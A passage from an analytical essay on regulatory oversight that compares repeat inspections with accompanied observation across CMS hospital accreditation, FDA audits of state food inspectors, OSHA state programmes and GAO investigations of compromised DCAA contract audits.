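The time between the two surveys causes another difficulty. The trade journalist A.J. Plunkett reported in *CMS Restarting Pilot Project Putting Agency Surveyors Side-by-Side with AO Teams* that accreditors complained the deficiencies might not have existed when their own inspectors were there. By regulation, a deficiency counted as missed only if it was reasonable to conclude that it had been present at the accreditor's survey. However, CMS's report to Congress describes this as a premise of the whole comparison and does not mention asking the state teams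 about each case.

Some of the deficiencies were probably new, but many are hard to explain that way. In outpatient surgery centres, state teams cited fire-safety problems with building construction 11 times in fiscal 2019 and 2020, and the accreditors had missed 10 of them. A building's construction rarely changes in two months. In hospitals, the accreditors missed 53 of the 165 sprinkler problems cited, though some sprinkler faults can appear quickly.

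The Joint Commission also missed problems other than fire safety. In fiscal 2019, it missed a serious deficiency in the physical environment at 23 percent of the 88 hospitals that state teams rechecked, and a serious deficiency in all other health and safety requirements combined at 31 percent.

CMS warns that small samples may raise an accreditor's miss rate. Its example cuts the number of surveys from 77 to 38 but keeps the 12 misses, so the rate rises from 16 to 32 percent. This is a mistake, because half as many surveys should produce about half as many misses. A smaller sample makes the rate less certain but doesn't tend to raise it. Even with 99 hospitals, chance alone could easily move the 42 percent rate by 10 points in either direction.

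The disparity rate also leaves out problems that both the accreditor and the state team missed, and the nursing-home surveys showed that state inspectors miss serious problems too. Accreditors may therefore have missed more than the rate suggests. However, the rate can also overstate what they missed, because it includes new deficiencies that arose after the accreditor's visit. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

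CMS cautioned that a high rate does not necessarily mean that an accreditor is doing badly. In the same report, it wrote that the rates had been above an acceptable level for most types of facility since fiscal 2000.

### The observation pilots

In March 2018, CMS set up a group to redesign the checks. In the resulting pilot, state inspectors accompanied the accreditor's team and scored its skill, knowledge and performance on a worksheet instead of carrying out a second inspection of the facility.

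The pilot ran from June 2018 to August 2019 and covered 30 surveys in 17 states, 11 of them in general hospitals. (CMS's report to Congress gives both 30 and 24 as the number for fiscal 2019. That fiscal year began in October 2018, after the pilot had started, so 24 is probably the number for the year and 30 the total.) CMS then halted the pilot to study the results and improve the method. The pandemic followed, and observation did not resume until October 2023.

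The first version of the pilot could show some of what accreditors missed, because the state observers filled in a shortened deficiency form as well as the worksheet. Plunkett reports that they noted problems the accreditor had missed, especially serious ones. But an observer who follows an accreditor's inspector round a hospital mostly sees the rooms and records that the inspector chooses. The observers could also suggest improvements on the spot, which may have hidden some misses, as it may have done in nursing homes. CMS has published scores for the accreditors' methods from this pilot, but no count of missed problems.

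The second version was even less suited to the purpose. Under the procedure that came with CMS's *Resuming Validation of Accrediting Organization Surveys* (2023), observers judged the inspector rather than inspecting the facility or assessing its compliance. They no longer had to fill in a deficiency form, even if they noticed a problem such as a blocked fire exit.

The Joint Commission's web page about the new surveys, *CMS Direct Observation Validation Surveys*, still defines the disparity rate by the serious deficiencies that observers identify and the accreditor misses. This conflicts with the page's statement that the accreditor's own team will identify all the findings. CMS's procedure supports that statement, so the definition is probably left over from the repeat surveys.

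The pilots did, however, show some ways inspectors miss problems. In the first pilot, observers found that some accreditors kept to a strict timetable for each part of the survey, even when a problem needed more investigation. Some did not consistently visit a hospital's off-site locations. Some relied on yes-or-no questions, which can miss subtle problems that run through an organisation. In some cases, inspectors may have accepted a spoken assurance from staff without checking it against records or their own observations.

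An accreditor can use findings like these to decide which habit to change, whereas a disparity rate of 42 percent shows only that something is wrong.

### The rule of June 2026

In February 2024, CMS proposed using both methods. It would have kept the repeat surveys, renaming their result the "outcome disparity rate", and added observation surveys with a separate "process disparity rate".

The final version, CMS's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026), came out on June 16, 2026, and takes effect on June 16, 2027. It keeps only the observation surveys. CMS dropped the outcome rate and removed the old disparity rate from its regulations. The process rate remains:

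process disparity rate = (expected − observed) ÷ expected × 100

"Expected" is the number of Medicare's main requirements, or "conditions", that the accreditor should have examined. "Observed" is the number that observers saw it examine. If observers saw an accreditor examine 75 of the 100 conditions it should have examined, its rate is 25 percent. CMS averages this rate over all the observed surveys in an accreditor's programme.

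In early results from the first pilot, the average was 10 percent in 11 hospitals, 19 percent in 8 outpatient surgery centres, 7 percent in 3 psychiatric hospitals and 1 percent in 3 home health agencies. CMS warns that these samples are too small to support wider conclusions.

The 10 percent for hospitals is the share of requirements that inspectors skipped, while the old 42 percent is the share of hospitals where they missed something serious. The lower figure therefore does not show that accreditors do better than the old one suggested. A team that examined every requirement but overlooked one serious problem in each hospital would have a process rate of 0 and a disparity rate under the old method of 100 percent.

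An accreditor whose process rate scores fall short of CMS's threshold must send CMS a plan of correction within 10 business days, and CMS will publish the plan. One commenter objected that publication would expose accreditors to lawsuits and might affect which accreditor a facility chooses. CMS replied that it had a duty to be open and that facilities should be able to make an informed choice.

### Why CMS gave up repeat surveys

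CMS received ten comments on the changes to its checks, and most commenters urged it to phase out or abandon repeat surveys. They argued that a second full survey burdened facilities, that there were too few inspectors to do it, and that it was unfair to judge an accreditor by a visit on a different date. The American Hospital Association (AHA) had asked for direct observation to reduce the rework and disruption of repeat surveys.

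CMS accepted these arguments. It concluded that observation was the most effective way to measure accreditors' performance and gave a more accurate picture. It cited its two pilots and the agreement of accreditors, state agencies, facilities and others. In its press release, CMS (2026) also promised a lighter burden on accreditors, state agencies and facilities.

The agreement is good evidence that observation is less trouble but weaker evidence that it is accurate, because accreditors and hospitals both had something to lose from a second survey. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Comments on CMS’ Proposed Rule* (2024) supported revising the checks, but CMS still planned to keep repeat surveys at the time, so the comments were not a request to replace them.

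One accreditor that had been through the observation surveys complained that observers had marked it down for not using the observers' preferred methods, even though no CMS requirement called for them. CMS agreed that personal preference should not affect scores and said that accreditors can ask for a second review of theirs. The accreditor had already called that review an extra burden. The complaint shows a weakness of scoring inspectors on their methods, because two competent inspectors may work differently and find the same problems. A repeat survey avoids this by comparing only what the two teams found.

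Another commenter objected that allowing a facility to lose its deemed status over a serious deficiency found during one of CMS's checks implied that an accreditor's survey was worth less than CMS's own. CMS replied that it had always had this power and that the power was one of its few tools for holding accreditors to its standards.

### Who the observers are

Accounts of the new system differ on who observes the accreditors. AHA describes state agencies accompanying them, while a fact sheet from CMS (2026) refers to observation "by CMS". The Joint Commission writes instead that CMS has hired two national organisations.

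The observers have changed over time, which explains most of the confusion about who they are. In the first pilot, they were state inspectors. When observation resumed in October 2023, CMS used national contractors because the state agencies had a backlog of surveys after the pandemic. The regulation that takes effect in June 2027 names state agency or CMS surveyors. It does not mention contractors, but CMS describes its contractor as working on its behalf, so it may well intend to keep using one.

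It is also unclear whether anyone is observing accreditors now. In the 2026 rule, CMS refers to a "2023-2024 pilot" and to when the programme "resumes", which suggests that it has stopped again.

### What observation gains and what it gives up

One clear advantage of observation as a measurement is that the observer and the inspector see the same hospital on the same day, so changes between visits can't explain differences in their findings. CMS had other ways to reduce the problem of changes between visits. It could have sent state teams sooner, and Plunkett notes that they sometimes arrived within days. It could also have required them to judge whether each missed deficiency was present at the first survey, as federal teams did in nursing homes.

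The commenters also argued that hospitals make changes right after an accreditor's visit. These changes can distort the comparison, but often in the accreditor's favour, because a problem fixed before the state team arrives never counts as a miss.

Hospitals clearly benefit from having one survey instead of two, but the saving for the government is less obvious. Each observer generally watches one inspector, so a team of five inspectors needs five observers, about as many people as a repeat survey would take. When accreditors changed or cancelled surveys a day or two beforehand, CMS had to rearrange its observers' travel, sometimes at extra cost. The Joint Commission reports that CMS expects to do fewer observation surveys than it did repeat surveys.

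The main loss is that CMS will no longer have a regular independent check on results. Whether this matters depends on how well a good method predicts good results. CMS published a little evidence on this when it proposed to use both rates. A sample chart, drawn from fiscal 2018 data, sorted 23 requirements by whether observers had raised concerns about the accreditors' method and by whether accreditors had also reported the deficiencies that state teams found in repeat surveys or complaint investigations.

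| | Accreditors' findings matched the state's | Accreditors' findings did not match |
|---|---|---|
| Observers had no concerns about the method | 6 | 6 |
| Observers had concerns | 6 | 5 |

Only 11 of the 23 requirements fall in the top left and bottom right boxes, about as many as one would expect if the two tests were unrelated. If good method led to good results, most would fall there. For six requirements, including emergency services, medical staff and radiology, observers saw nothing wrong but the accreditors' findings fell short.

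The chart is only an illustration, based on little data. The pilot had been running for four months when fiscal 2018 ended, so the observation figures probably come from about six surveys, and the two tests used different facilities. The chart also lists physical environment among the hospital requirements where accreditors' findings matched the state's, although CMS elsewhere calls it the biggest source of missed deficiencies. The chart therefore cannot prove that observation fails to predict results, but CMS offers no better evidence that it does predict them. The 2024 plan to run both kinds of survey would have provided better evidence.

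Inspectors may also work differently when someone is watching. CMS told accreditors in advance which surveys it would observe, and had worried that they would send their best teams. It now considers the worry unfounded because it rarely saw the same inspectors or teams twice. That makes it unlikely that accreditors kept sending the same few top inspectors, but they could still have chosen from a larger pool of good ones. It also doesn't show whether ordinary inspectors take more care when observed.

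From June 2027, the observation surveys are supposed to be a surprise to the accreditor too, although CMS says it may have to relax this because of the scheduling problems. Surprise would prevent accreditors from choosing their teams to suit the observation, but inspectors could still be more thorough once they knew an observer was present. The process rate may be especially easy to improve, because an inspector who knows that the observer is counting requirements can make sure to cover every one.

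Federal inspectors of nursing homes did both repeat and accompanied surveys in 1999, and found far more serious problems in the repeat ones. For hospitals, the main remaining independent check is the complaint survey, in which state inspectors follow up an allegation from a patient, relative or staff member. These surveys found 1,210 serious deficiencies in accredited hospitals between fiscal 2019 and 2021. They can't replace a representative sample, since they cover only facilities that someone has complained about. They also tend to find different kinds of problems. The most common were breaches of patients' rights, poor nursing and poor infection control. The physical environment was not among the top five, and few patients would notice a problem such as a faulty fire barrier.

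CMS could still recover part of what it lost when it replaced repeat inspections. The new regulation lets CMS act on any deficiency found during an observation survey, settle disagreements between observers and accreditors, and order another survey of the facility. CMS could therefore ask observers to list the deficiencies the accreditor missed, then publish the totals. The regulation does not require this, and the only score it defines is the process rate.

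## Food plants and workplaces: joint and independent checks of state inspectors

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees most American food except meat and poultry, but state inspectors visit many of the plants for it. In the late 1990s, it had two arrangements with the states. Under a contract, FDA paid a state to inspect plants by federal rules. Under a partnership agreement, a state inspected by its own rules, without federal pay, and shared the results. The two arrangements produced 61 percent of the food inspections in FDA's national database in an average year, according to *FDA Oversight of State Food Firm Inspections* (2000), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services. The office is the internal watchdog for the department, which includes both FDA and the nursing-home agency.

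FDA checked the contract inspections in two ways. In a joint audit, a form of accompanied review, an FDA inspector went with the state inspector, watched the work and gave feedback on the spot. In an independent audit, FDA inspected the same plant within 30 days after the state inspection to see whether the findings matched.

FDA did not audit partnership inspections, either jointly or independently. Its staff sometimes inspected plants with state staff, but FDA and state officials regarded these visits as training and told the inspector general that an audit would be inappropriate. The visits were also rare. In one FDA district, states did more than 500 seafood inspections under partnerships, and FDA joined fewer than five.

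### How often FDA checked

FDA's rules based the number of audits for each contract on its size. A contract for 301 to 900 inspections required 22 audits a year, which FDA could halve if the first year went well. Texas had a contract for 353 inspections in fiscal 1998, so FDA should have done at least 11 audits there, but it did none.

Nationally, the number of audits fell from 253 in 1993 to 104 in 1998. The states were doing fewer contract inspections by then, but the audited share also fell, from 3.4 to 2.4 percent. FDA did no audits in 21 of the 38 states with contracts in 1998. Many district officials told the inspector general that audits duplicated the states' work. No law required FDA to inspect a minimum number of food plants, so food inspections got the resources left over after the work that Congress required. Audits of the states competed with FDA's own inspections for those resources.

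### What the two kinds of audit found

The inspector general collected FDA's fiscal 1998 evaluations for 34 of the 40 contracts. They list 41 joint audits, 65 independent audits and 3 deficiencies. The total of 106 audits is two more than FDA's national total for the year, so at least one of the counts is slightly wrong. The table groups the contracts by the kind of audit FDA used.

| Contracts where FDA did | Number of contracts | Joint audits | Independent audits | Deficiencies |
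|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint audits only | 6 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Both kinds | 4 | 18 | 22 | 0 |
| Independent audits only | 9 | 0 | 43 | 3 |
| No audits | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A "deficiency" here is probably a fault in the state's inspection. The inspector general's report describes it in one place as a fault in the food plant, but three deficiencies would then be far too few. Connecticut's own inspectors, for example, found something to correct in 47 percent of their contract inspections between 1996 and 1998.

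All three deficiencies came from independent audits, as the nursing-home comparison would suggest. But if the kind of audit made no difference, all three would still fall among the independent audits by chance almost one time in four. The evaluations also did not make clear whether 13 of the 65 audits counted as independent were independent or joint. The inspector general assumed they were independent because that was FDA's usual method. If all 13 were joint, the chance drops to about one in nine, and the evidence is still weak.

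The three deficiencies also came from only two states, Arkansas and Connecticut, where FDA did three independent audits in total. The other 62 independent audits, in other states, found no deficiencies. This looks more like a difference between state programmes, or between the FDA offices that judged them, than an effect of the method. The fairest comparison is in the second row, where FDA used both methods on the same contracts and found no deficiencies with either.

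The food audits therefore don't show the gap found in nursing homes, 69 percent against 1 percent, mainly because the independent audits found so few problems. At the nursing-home rate of 69 percent, 65 repeat inspections would have found about 45 problems.

### Why independent audits may have found so little

State food inspectors may have missed less than nursing-home inspectors did. Food inspections were also much smaller jobs, averaging 5.7 hours, whereas a team of nursing-home inspectors spent several days in a home. There was therefore less on which the results of two food inspections could differ.

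However, there are signs that the audits were not very good at detecting problems. At most, FDA's auditors filled in their own inspection report, without assessing the state's work in writing. Of the 34 evaluations, 13 did not assess the state's performance at all, and another 14 made only general remarks, such as that the state had a good record. Auditors chose plants largely by location and their own schedules, and several FDA staff doubted that the audits covered the riskiest and most complex plants.

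The state inspectors' results also varied more than would be expected if they all applied the same standard. New York's inspectors put 24 percent of contract inspections between 1996 and 1998 in the most serious category, which leads to a recommendation for legal or administrative sanctions. New Jersey's inspectors put none of 1,009 inspections in that category, although they found lesser faults in 83 percent. Part of the difference may come from the plants, and part from FDA's district offices, which gave states different advice on how to classify cases where the state had already acted under its own law. FDA did nine independent audits in New Jersey in fiscal 1998 and recorded no deficiencies. It did no joint or independent audits in New York.

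FDA also had reasons to avoid finding fault with the states' inspections. It could not afford to replace them, and it relied on the states for powers it lacked, such as closing a plant by revoking its licence. Several FDA and state officials worried that this dependence made it harder for FDA to criticise the states. The pressure would affect both joint and independent checks, but an auditor who has spent the day with a state inspector probably feels it more.

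FDA's auditors may not always have been more expert than the state inspectors they audited. The Association of Food and Drug Officials, whose comments the inspector general summarised, wrote that many state programmes had more expertise than FDA's district offices. FDA's formal training fell from 23,749 hours in 1992 to 13,992 in 1998. If an auditor does not recognise a faulty canning process, the audit will not show that the state inspector missed it, whether the auditor accompanies the inspector or visits three weeks later.

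Some disagreements between auditors and state inspectors come from different readings of a rule rather than from differences in skill. Seafood plants must write a plan that lists the hazards in their process and how they control each one. FDA expected the plan to cover allergens that the label might fail to declare, but one state's inspectors only checked that the label listed all the ingredients. An independent auditor would count the missing part of the plan as a problem the state had overlooked, even though its inspector had followed the state's reading of the rule. An auditor who was present at the inspection would see why the inspector hadn't checked for it.

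### The case for joint audits

The HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) recommended that FDA make joint audits its main method, a year after GAO had criticised the nursing-home programme for relying on accompanied surveys. OIG noted that a plant can change in the 30 days allowed for an independent audit, and that some districts struggled to meet even that deadline. It also said that an independent audit shows little about how the state inspector reached a conclusion and judges the inspector indirectly, through the condition of the plant, whereas a joint audit lets FDA see the inspector's work.

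These are good reasons to think that joint audits are better for training. The evidence that they are also better for assessing inspectors consists of opinions. FDA's district offices consistently said that joint audits were more useful for this purpose, and state officials said that joint audits improved their inspections. The National Fisheries Institute, a trade group, said joint audits were more effective and less burdensome. None of them had measured how many problems each method missed, and states and food companies had an obvious reason to prefer the check that spared them a second inspection. The inspector general's staff watched two joint audits and one independent audit, but only to learn how FDA did them.

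The inspector general also did not discuss the Hawthorne effect, which GAO had raised against accompanied surveys and which applies equally to food plants.

Still, the inspector general advised FDA to keep doing some independent audits as a secondary check, both at random and where it had a particular reason for concern.

### FDA ends independent audits

FDA had begun to change its approach before the report came out. In February 2000, a senior official told the districts to concentrate on joint audits that year, to cover 5 percent of contract inspections, and to accompany every state inspector at least once in three years.

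In August 2006, FDA's *State Contracts-Evaluation of Inspectional Performance* went further, stating that independent audits were "no longer an oversight option". The directive presents this as part of carrying out the inspector general's recommendations, although the inspector general had advised keeping some independent audits. FDA gave up repeat checks of food inspections about 14 years before CMS suspended them for hospitals.

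The directive also fixed some weaknesses of the old audits. Auditors now had to take a course on auditing and fill in a standard form, and FDA had to audit at least 7 percent of each state's contract inspections. Auditors use the form to rate the inspector's conduct. The first item in FDA's *Guidance for Completing the Contract Audit Form*, for example, is whether the inspector checked the plant's file for the previous report and any complaints before the visit. An independent audit could not easily reveal that an inspector had skipped this step, and skipping it could plausibly lead the inspector to miss a recurring problem.

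Other parts of the directive make the audits a weaker measure of inspectors' ordinary work. It recommends that FDA and state managers schedule the audits together, which gives the state a chance to prepare. It also lets districts count some training visits towards the 7 percent, even though a trainer is there to change how the inspector works.

States could also take over the audits of their own inspectors. FDA then does what it calls a verification audit, in which it watches a state auditor who is watching a state inspector. This adds another audited layer to the two described earlier, and people at every layer are observed while they work.

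### What accompanied audits found by 2011

In December 2011, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Vulnerabilities in FDA's Oversight of State Food Facility Inspections* examined the subject again. By then, FDA had contracts with 41 states, and audits in 10 of them had found systemic problems that needed correction.

Accompanied audits can therefore find real weaknesses, as they did in several of the nursing-home states. Better forms and training may have helped, since the joint audits of 1998 had recorded no deficiencies. But the two results are hard to compare because the 1998 figure is a count of individual deficiencies and the later one is a count of states with a recurring problem. The inspector general's summary does not describe the problems, so they could be anything from overlooked contamination to poor paperwork. FDA also no longer had independent audits to compare with the results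 in the other 31 states.

FDA had started to correct the problems in only 4 of the 10 states. It had also missed its 7 percent minimum in 14 states. CIDRAP News' *Auditor faults FDA oversight of food inspections by states* (2011) reports that FDA left 85 of the 222 required audits in those states undone and mostly blamed a shortage of inspectors and travel money. Switching to accompanied audits had evidently not cut costs enough for FDA to do them all.

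FDA also understated some serious findings from state inspections. FDA officials responsible for 11 states said they would never give a state's inspection the most serious classification, whatever the inspector had found, which contradicted FDA's own guidance. An audit of the state inspector would not expose this, because the understatement happened after the inspection.

CIDRAP News also reports the inspector general's example of what was at stake, a peanut plant that caused a major *Salmonella* outbreak in 2009 after a state agency had inspected it several times on FDA's behalf. This suggests that ordinary inspections missed something important, but it doesn't show which kind of audit would have caught it. Either kind would have needed luck, because if FDA audited 7 percent of inspections at random, a plant that the state inspected three times would have had about a 20 percent chance of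 at least one audited visit.

### Current practice

State inspectors still do much of this work. The National Agricultural Law Center counts 48 current contracts covering 43 states and Puerto Rico. The latest version of the audit rules took effect on July 23, 2025. FDA explains that it also applies to animal food, eggs and medical devices.

The contract audit is still an accompanied review. FDA combines a year's audits in each contract programme into one rating:

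audit performance rating = acceptable ÷ (acceptable + needs improvement) × 100

The auditor marks each item on the form as "acceptable" or "needs improvement", and at least 80 percent of a state's items must be acceptable. If auditors watch ten inspections, mark 20 items each time, and rate 30 of the 200 items "needs improvement", the state scores 85 percent and passes. Every item counts the same, so a state that failed the same item in all ten inspections, and no others, would score 95 percent, even if that item mattered most for finding contamination. The 2006 directive addressed this weakness separately by requiring action when several audits found fault with the same item.

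State food inspectors tend to score high. FDA's *FMD-76 State Contracts*, a table of results for 2022–2023, gives Virginia 100 percent for its human-food inspections, Wisconsin 92 percent and Washington 91 percent. Wyoming's nursing-home inspectors also did well under observation, but repeat surveys there found that they had missed serious problems. The three states may well have good food inspectors, but without repeat inspections, high scores can't rule out similar misses.

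The same table gives the current minimum as two audits of each inspector in 36 months. At that minimum, an inspector who does 40 contract inspections a year would do 118 out of 120 with no auditor present.

### Workplace safety

American workplace inspections have a similar arrangement. A 1970 law lets a state run its own workplace-safety inspections if its programme is at least as effective as the federal one, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) monitors the states that do. Federal staff can go along with a state inspector or make a separate spot check. Comparing the two methods would require counts of the hazards that state inspectors missed under each. Such counts are hard to find, so workplace safety can't be used as evidence for or against the nursing-home result.

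Whether joint or independent checks work better may also depend on the workplace. A construction crew may fill in an unsupported trench within days, so a later spot check would not reveal that the state inspector had overlooked it. A factory press without a guard will probably still lack one a month later, and federal staff could find it then without having influenced the first inspection.

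## Defence contractors: government auditors with offices on site

At some American weapons makers, government auditors have permanent offices on site, whereas overseers of nursing homes, hospitals and food plants visit for a few days. The auditors work for the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), which the Pentagon set up in 1965 to check what its contractors charge. DCAA examines the prices a company proposes before the Pentagon signs a contract, and the costs the company claims afterwards. It also audits the systems that produce these numbers, such as accounting, cost estimating and billing. In the 2000s, it rated each system "adequate", "inadequate in part" or "inadequate".

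An "adequate" opinion affects oversight for years. A company with an adequate billing system can send invoices to the paying office without a government review first. DCAA's auditors also test less in later audits because they assume the system works, so one lenient opinion can lead to more missed problems.

According to GAO's *DCAA Audits* (2008), DCAA had about 3,500 auditors in 2007 and more than 300 offices. The agency places resident offices at larger contractors' facilities to make audits easier. A branch office can serve several companies, and the one GAO investigated audited at least five.

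The investigation began in 2006, after complaints to a fraud hotline about DCAA offices in California. GAO examined 14 audits from two offices and a set of pricing audits from a third office. Its investigators interviewed more than 50 people and read the working papers, in which auditors record what they tested and found, but did not redo the audits. In all 14 audits, the working papers did not support DCAA's opinion.

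### A scope agreed in advance

One of the 14 audits covered one of the five largest defence contractors, where DCAA had a resident office. In 2000 and 2001, DCAA reported that the company's estimates of labour hours were unsound. The Pentagon then set up a team to fix the estimates, and DCAA's auditors sat on it with company managers, Air Force staff and contracting officials.

In March 2002, DCAA began to test whether the fix had worked. The resident auditor, who ran the office, had agreed on the terms with the company in a "letter of understanding". DCAA would examine estimates from the proposals that the company issued between March and June, so the company knew in advance which ones the auditors would see. The auditors would review the estimates at three stages, tell the company what to correct, and base their opinion on the final, corrected versions. Auditors told GAO that DCAA normally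 lets a company produce several final proposals and then picks some at random.

GAO concluded that these terms in effect decided the opinion beforehand. The company produced the final estimates with the auditors' help, so the estimates could not show what its system would produce without that help.

DCAA's auditors found a risk of $11 million in unsupported labour charges in the company's estimates, and in October 2002 they drafted an opinion of "inadequate in part". The company's head of estimating had already told them that he would take such an opinion to "the highest level possible" in the government. In November, DCAA promoted the audit's supervisor and moved him to other work, although he had asked to finish this audit first. In January, the resident auditor emailed the senior auditor, telling him to change the working papers. An Air Force official told GAO that he knew the resident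 auditor had threatened the senior auditor with personnel action, and that he had advised the senior auditor not to lose his job over it. The senior auditor gave in, and in February 2003 DCAA reported that the company's estimating system was adequate.

DCAA denied there had been an up-front agreement and said the original auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their draft. GAO replied that the working papers clearly documented the agreement. The Pentagon's inspector general had also concluded in January 2007 that the evidence supported the original draft.

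The auditors found the problem despite the agreed scope. In 2007 the new supervisor used that scope as a defence, writing that only the final estimates should have counted and leaving the earlier versions out of her analysis.

### Problems found and then dropped

Many of the misses in GAO's investigation were probably problems that auditors found but their reports left out. GAO grouped the audits into 13 cases, and in 9 of them a supervisor or manager changed the auditor's draft conclusions without adequate evidence, or told someone else to.

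In a 2005 audit at the branch office, an auditor identified four possible breaches of a rule on how companies divide head-office costs among their divisions. DCAA moved her to another team. Three months later, the supervisor asked a different auditor to write a report with a clean opinion, who wrote it in a day, using standard wording and without reading the working papers. In September 2007, another DCAA audit found that the company had broken the rule during the period in question, confirming that the first report had missed a breach.

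In another branch audit, the auditor found errors in 24 percent of a small sample of cost accounts and wanted to test more. The supervisor disagreed and changed the draft opinion from "inadequate in part" to "adequate".

Some of the dropped findings were not real problems. GAO accepted that the supervisor was right to delete two of the four possible breaches in the head-office case. In a billing audit, the auditor's finding of $3.5 million in possible overcharges rested on a flawed test. But the supervisor deleted the finding without ordering a better test, so nobody knew whether the company had overcharged.

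DCAA replied that the 13 cases were a very small part of the three offices' work and that it did not agree with the "totality" of GAO's conclusions. It conceded that some audits had needed more work and that supervisors had often failed to document why they dropped findings, but said it had no evidence that supervisors had removed findings "willfully". Its point about numbers is fair. The branch office alone did 1,256 assignments in fiscal 2004 to 2006, and the 13 cases came from complaints, so they can't give a failure rate.

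### Resident and branch offices both failed

Two of the three offices were resident offices, each at one of the five largest contractors. The third, the branch office, produced 10 of the 13 cases. The table sorts GAO's findings by type of office.

| Problem | Resident offices (3 cases) | Branch office (10 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Working papers did not support the opinion | 3 | 10 |
| Draft opinion changed without sufficient documentation | 2 | 7 |
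| Too little work to support the conclusions | 1 | 9 |
| Outsiders compromised the auditors' independence | 3 | 0 |

Auditors at the branch dropped findings and tested too little even though they weren't based at the contractor's site, so being based on site can't be the whole cause of these failures.

The last row is the best evidence that location mattered. If the 13 cases were a random sample, the probability of all three independence problems falling in the resident offices by chance would be 1 in 286. But the cases were not a random sample, and the three with independence problems came from just two offices. It also matters who applied the pressure and who gave way to it.

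One of the three was the 2002 agreement, and another concerned the same company's 2006 proposal for satellite launches. The company had built its launch business around commercial customers who never came, and DCAA's auditors worried that it was passing the resulting losses on to the government. DCAA had given an earlier version of the proposal an adverse opinion, and Air Force lawyers had said the Air Force could not negotiate the contract if DCAA did so again. In December 2005, Air Force buyers and company officials discussed this obstacle with a regional DCAA manager. She later watched the company demonstrate its accounting and concluded that it complied with the rules. The auditors told GAO that she instructed them to keep accounting-rule problems out of the working papers and had their draft opinion changed from adverse to "inadequate in part". The revised opinion allowed the Air Force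 to negotiate a $967 million contract.

DCAA denied that pressure had influenced the opinion. The DOD Inspector General re-examined the audit in *Defense Contract Audit Agency Audit Work Deficiencies and Abusive Work Environment* (2009) and agreed with GAO. The inspector general found that the flawed audit may have let the company recover $271 million in costs that the government should not have paid. The Air Force had already paid $101 million of this when it suspended payments in late 2008.

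In the launch case, the auditors at the resident office objected, but the manager who gave way supervised several offices. Proximity to the company therefore does not explain this failure well.

At the other resident office, the pressure came from government contracting officers, who use DCAA's reports to negotiate prices. They sometimes told auditors to issue a report within 20 days using whatever information they had, and not to mention what was missing. Two supervisors there signed 62 reports connected with $6.4 billion in negotiations, and admitted they generally reviewed the final working papers only after the reports had gone out. DCAA had put trainees on at least 18 of these audits.

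The relationship between a resident auditor and the company looks central only in the 2002 agreement. Even there, the company threatened to appeal to the auditors' superiors, a threat it could equally have made to auditors in a branch office.

The two offices with the most cases also had a manager in common. The resident auditor who ordered the changes in 2003 later managed the branch, where she oversaw the audits in all ten of its cases. Similar failures occurred under her away from the contractor's site, which suggests that management mattered more than location. She may have brought habits from the resident office with her, but if so, moving auditors off site would not have been enough to end them.

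### The nationwide review

In *DCAA Audits* (2009), GAO looked beyond California, reviewing 69 assignments from fiscal 2004 to 2006 at seven offices across all five DCAA regions. It found serious deficiencies in 65 and lesser faults in the other four. GAO chose offices that gave mostly clean opinions because later decisions rely on those opinions, so 65 out of 69 is not an estimate for the whole agency.

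The most common serious fault was too little testing. Of 37 audits of contractors' systems, 33 lacked enough evidence for their opinions. In one, an auditor checked the controls on costs at a division that billed the government about $1 billion a year. He tested 12 of about 22,000 transactions. Six of those 12 were supplier payments worth a total of $86, out of $50 million.

Suppose that one transaction in twenty is wrong. The chance that a random sample of n transactions contains no errors is:

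chance of a clean sample = 0.95ⁿ

An auditor who tested 12 transactions would have a 54 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 45, the minimum in the federal audit manual that GAO cites, the chance falls to 10 percent. Several of the audits tested only two or three items, and with two the chance is 90 percent. The auditors generally did not pick their samples at random, so the real chances of missing a problem may be higher.

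GAO did not redo the auditors' work, but some outside checks suggest what they missed. In 2005, an auditor tested fewer than 20 of one company's 5,530 invoices and approved its billing. A year later, a separate GAO audit found that the company had overcharged the FBI by more than $400,000 during that period. In September 2006, DCAA called another company's billing system adequate, eight months after an Army fraud investigation into false billing there ended in a $2.8 million settlement.

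GAO found that auditors' independence was compromised in 7 of the 37 system audits. In one, DCAA's auditors had helped a large contractor write its billing procedures and then approved them. In another, an auditor said he had skipped some tests because "the contractor would not appreciate it". Working close to a company could easily lead to such deference, but GAO broke these results down by region rather than type of office, so they don't show whether on-site auditors were more deferential. One of the weak audits was of a contractor with only about $40 million a year in government sales, which probably did not have its own resident office.

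DCAA had disputed GAO's overall conclusions in 2008, but by July 2009 it had withdrawn 80 audit reports, 62 related to the 2008 investigation and 18 to the nationwide review. DCAA officials said that the evidence was outdated, insufficient or inconsistent with the reported opinions. The Pentagon accepted most of the recommendations but objected that it might not have enough staff for the extra testing. GAO answered that auditing standards had always required sufficient evidence.

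### Pressure to finish and to please customers

GAO blamed the failures mainly on DCAA's management, which rewarded the number of audits rather than their quality. In fiscal 2008, about 3,600 auditors issued 22,349 reports, or roughly six each. DCAA judged its offices by measures such as cost per audit hour and dollars audited per hour. Several managers said it did so because they feared the Pentagon would give the work to private firms.

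The timing of the branch office's reports fits this explanation. It issued 92 percent of its 2005 reports on contractors' systems, and 83 percent of its 2006 ones, in the last two weeks of the fiscal year, when its annual targets fell due. Elsewhere, one auditor who suspected fraud asked for more hours to test for it, and her managers marked down her performance for testing too much and exceeding her budget.

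A bad opinion also made more work for DCAA. The agency had to return within six months to see whether the company had fixed the problem, and do more testing in other audits. If it found a billing system inadequate, it might have to check the company's invoices before payment, which it could stop doing if it approved the system. GAO thought the extra work gave auditors a reason to be lenient. The Pentagon disagreed and said supervisors' reviews dealt with the concern. But supervisors had often removed the findings themselves, and DCAA took more than 200 contractors off direct billing in the year or so after the 2008 report.

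The DOD Inspector General interviewed 68 current and recent employees of the first resident office and the branch. Of these, 32 said unreasonable performance targets put them under pressure, and 26 said they worked unpaid overtime.

| | Resident office (31 people) | Branch office (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Felt pressure from performance targets | 20 | 12 |
| Worked unpaid overtime | 20 | 6 |
| Had seen unprofessional behaviour | 6 | 16 |

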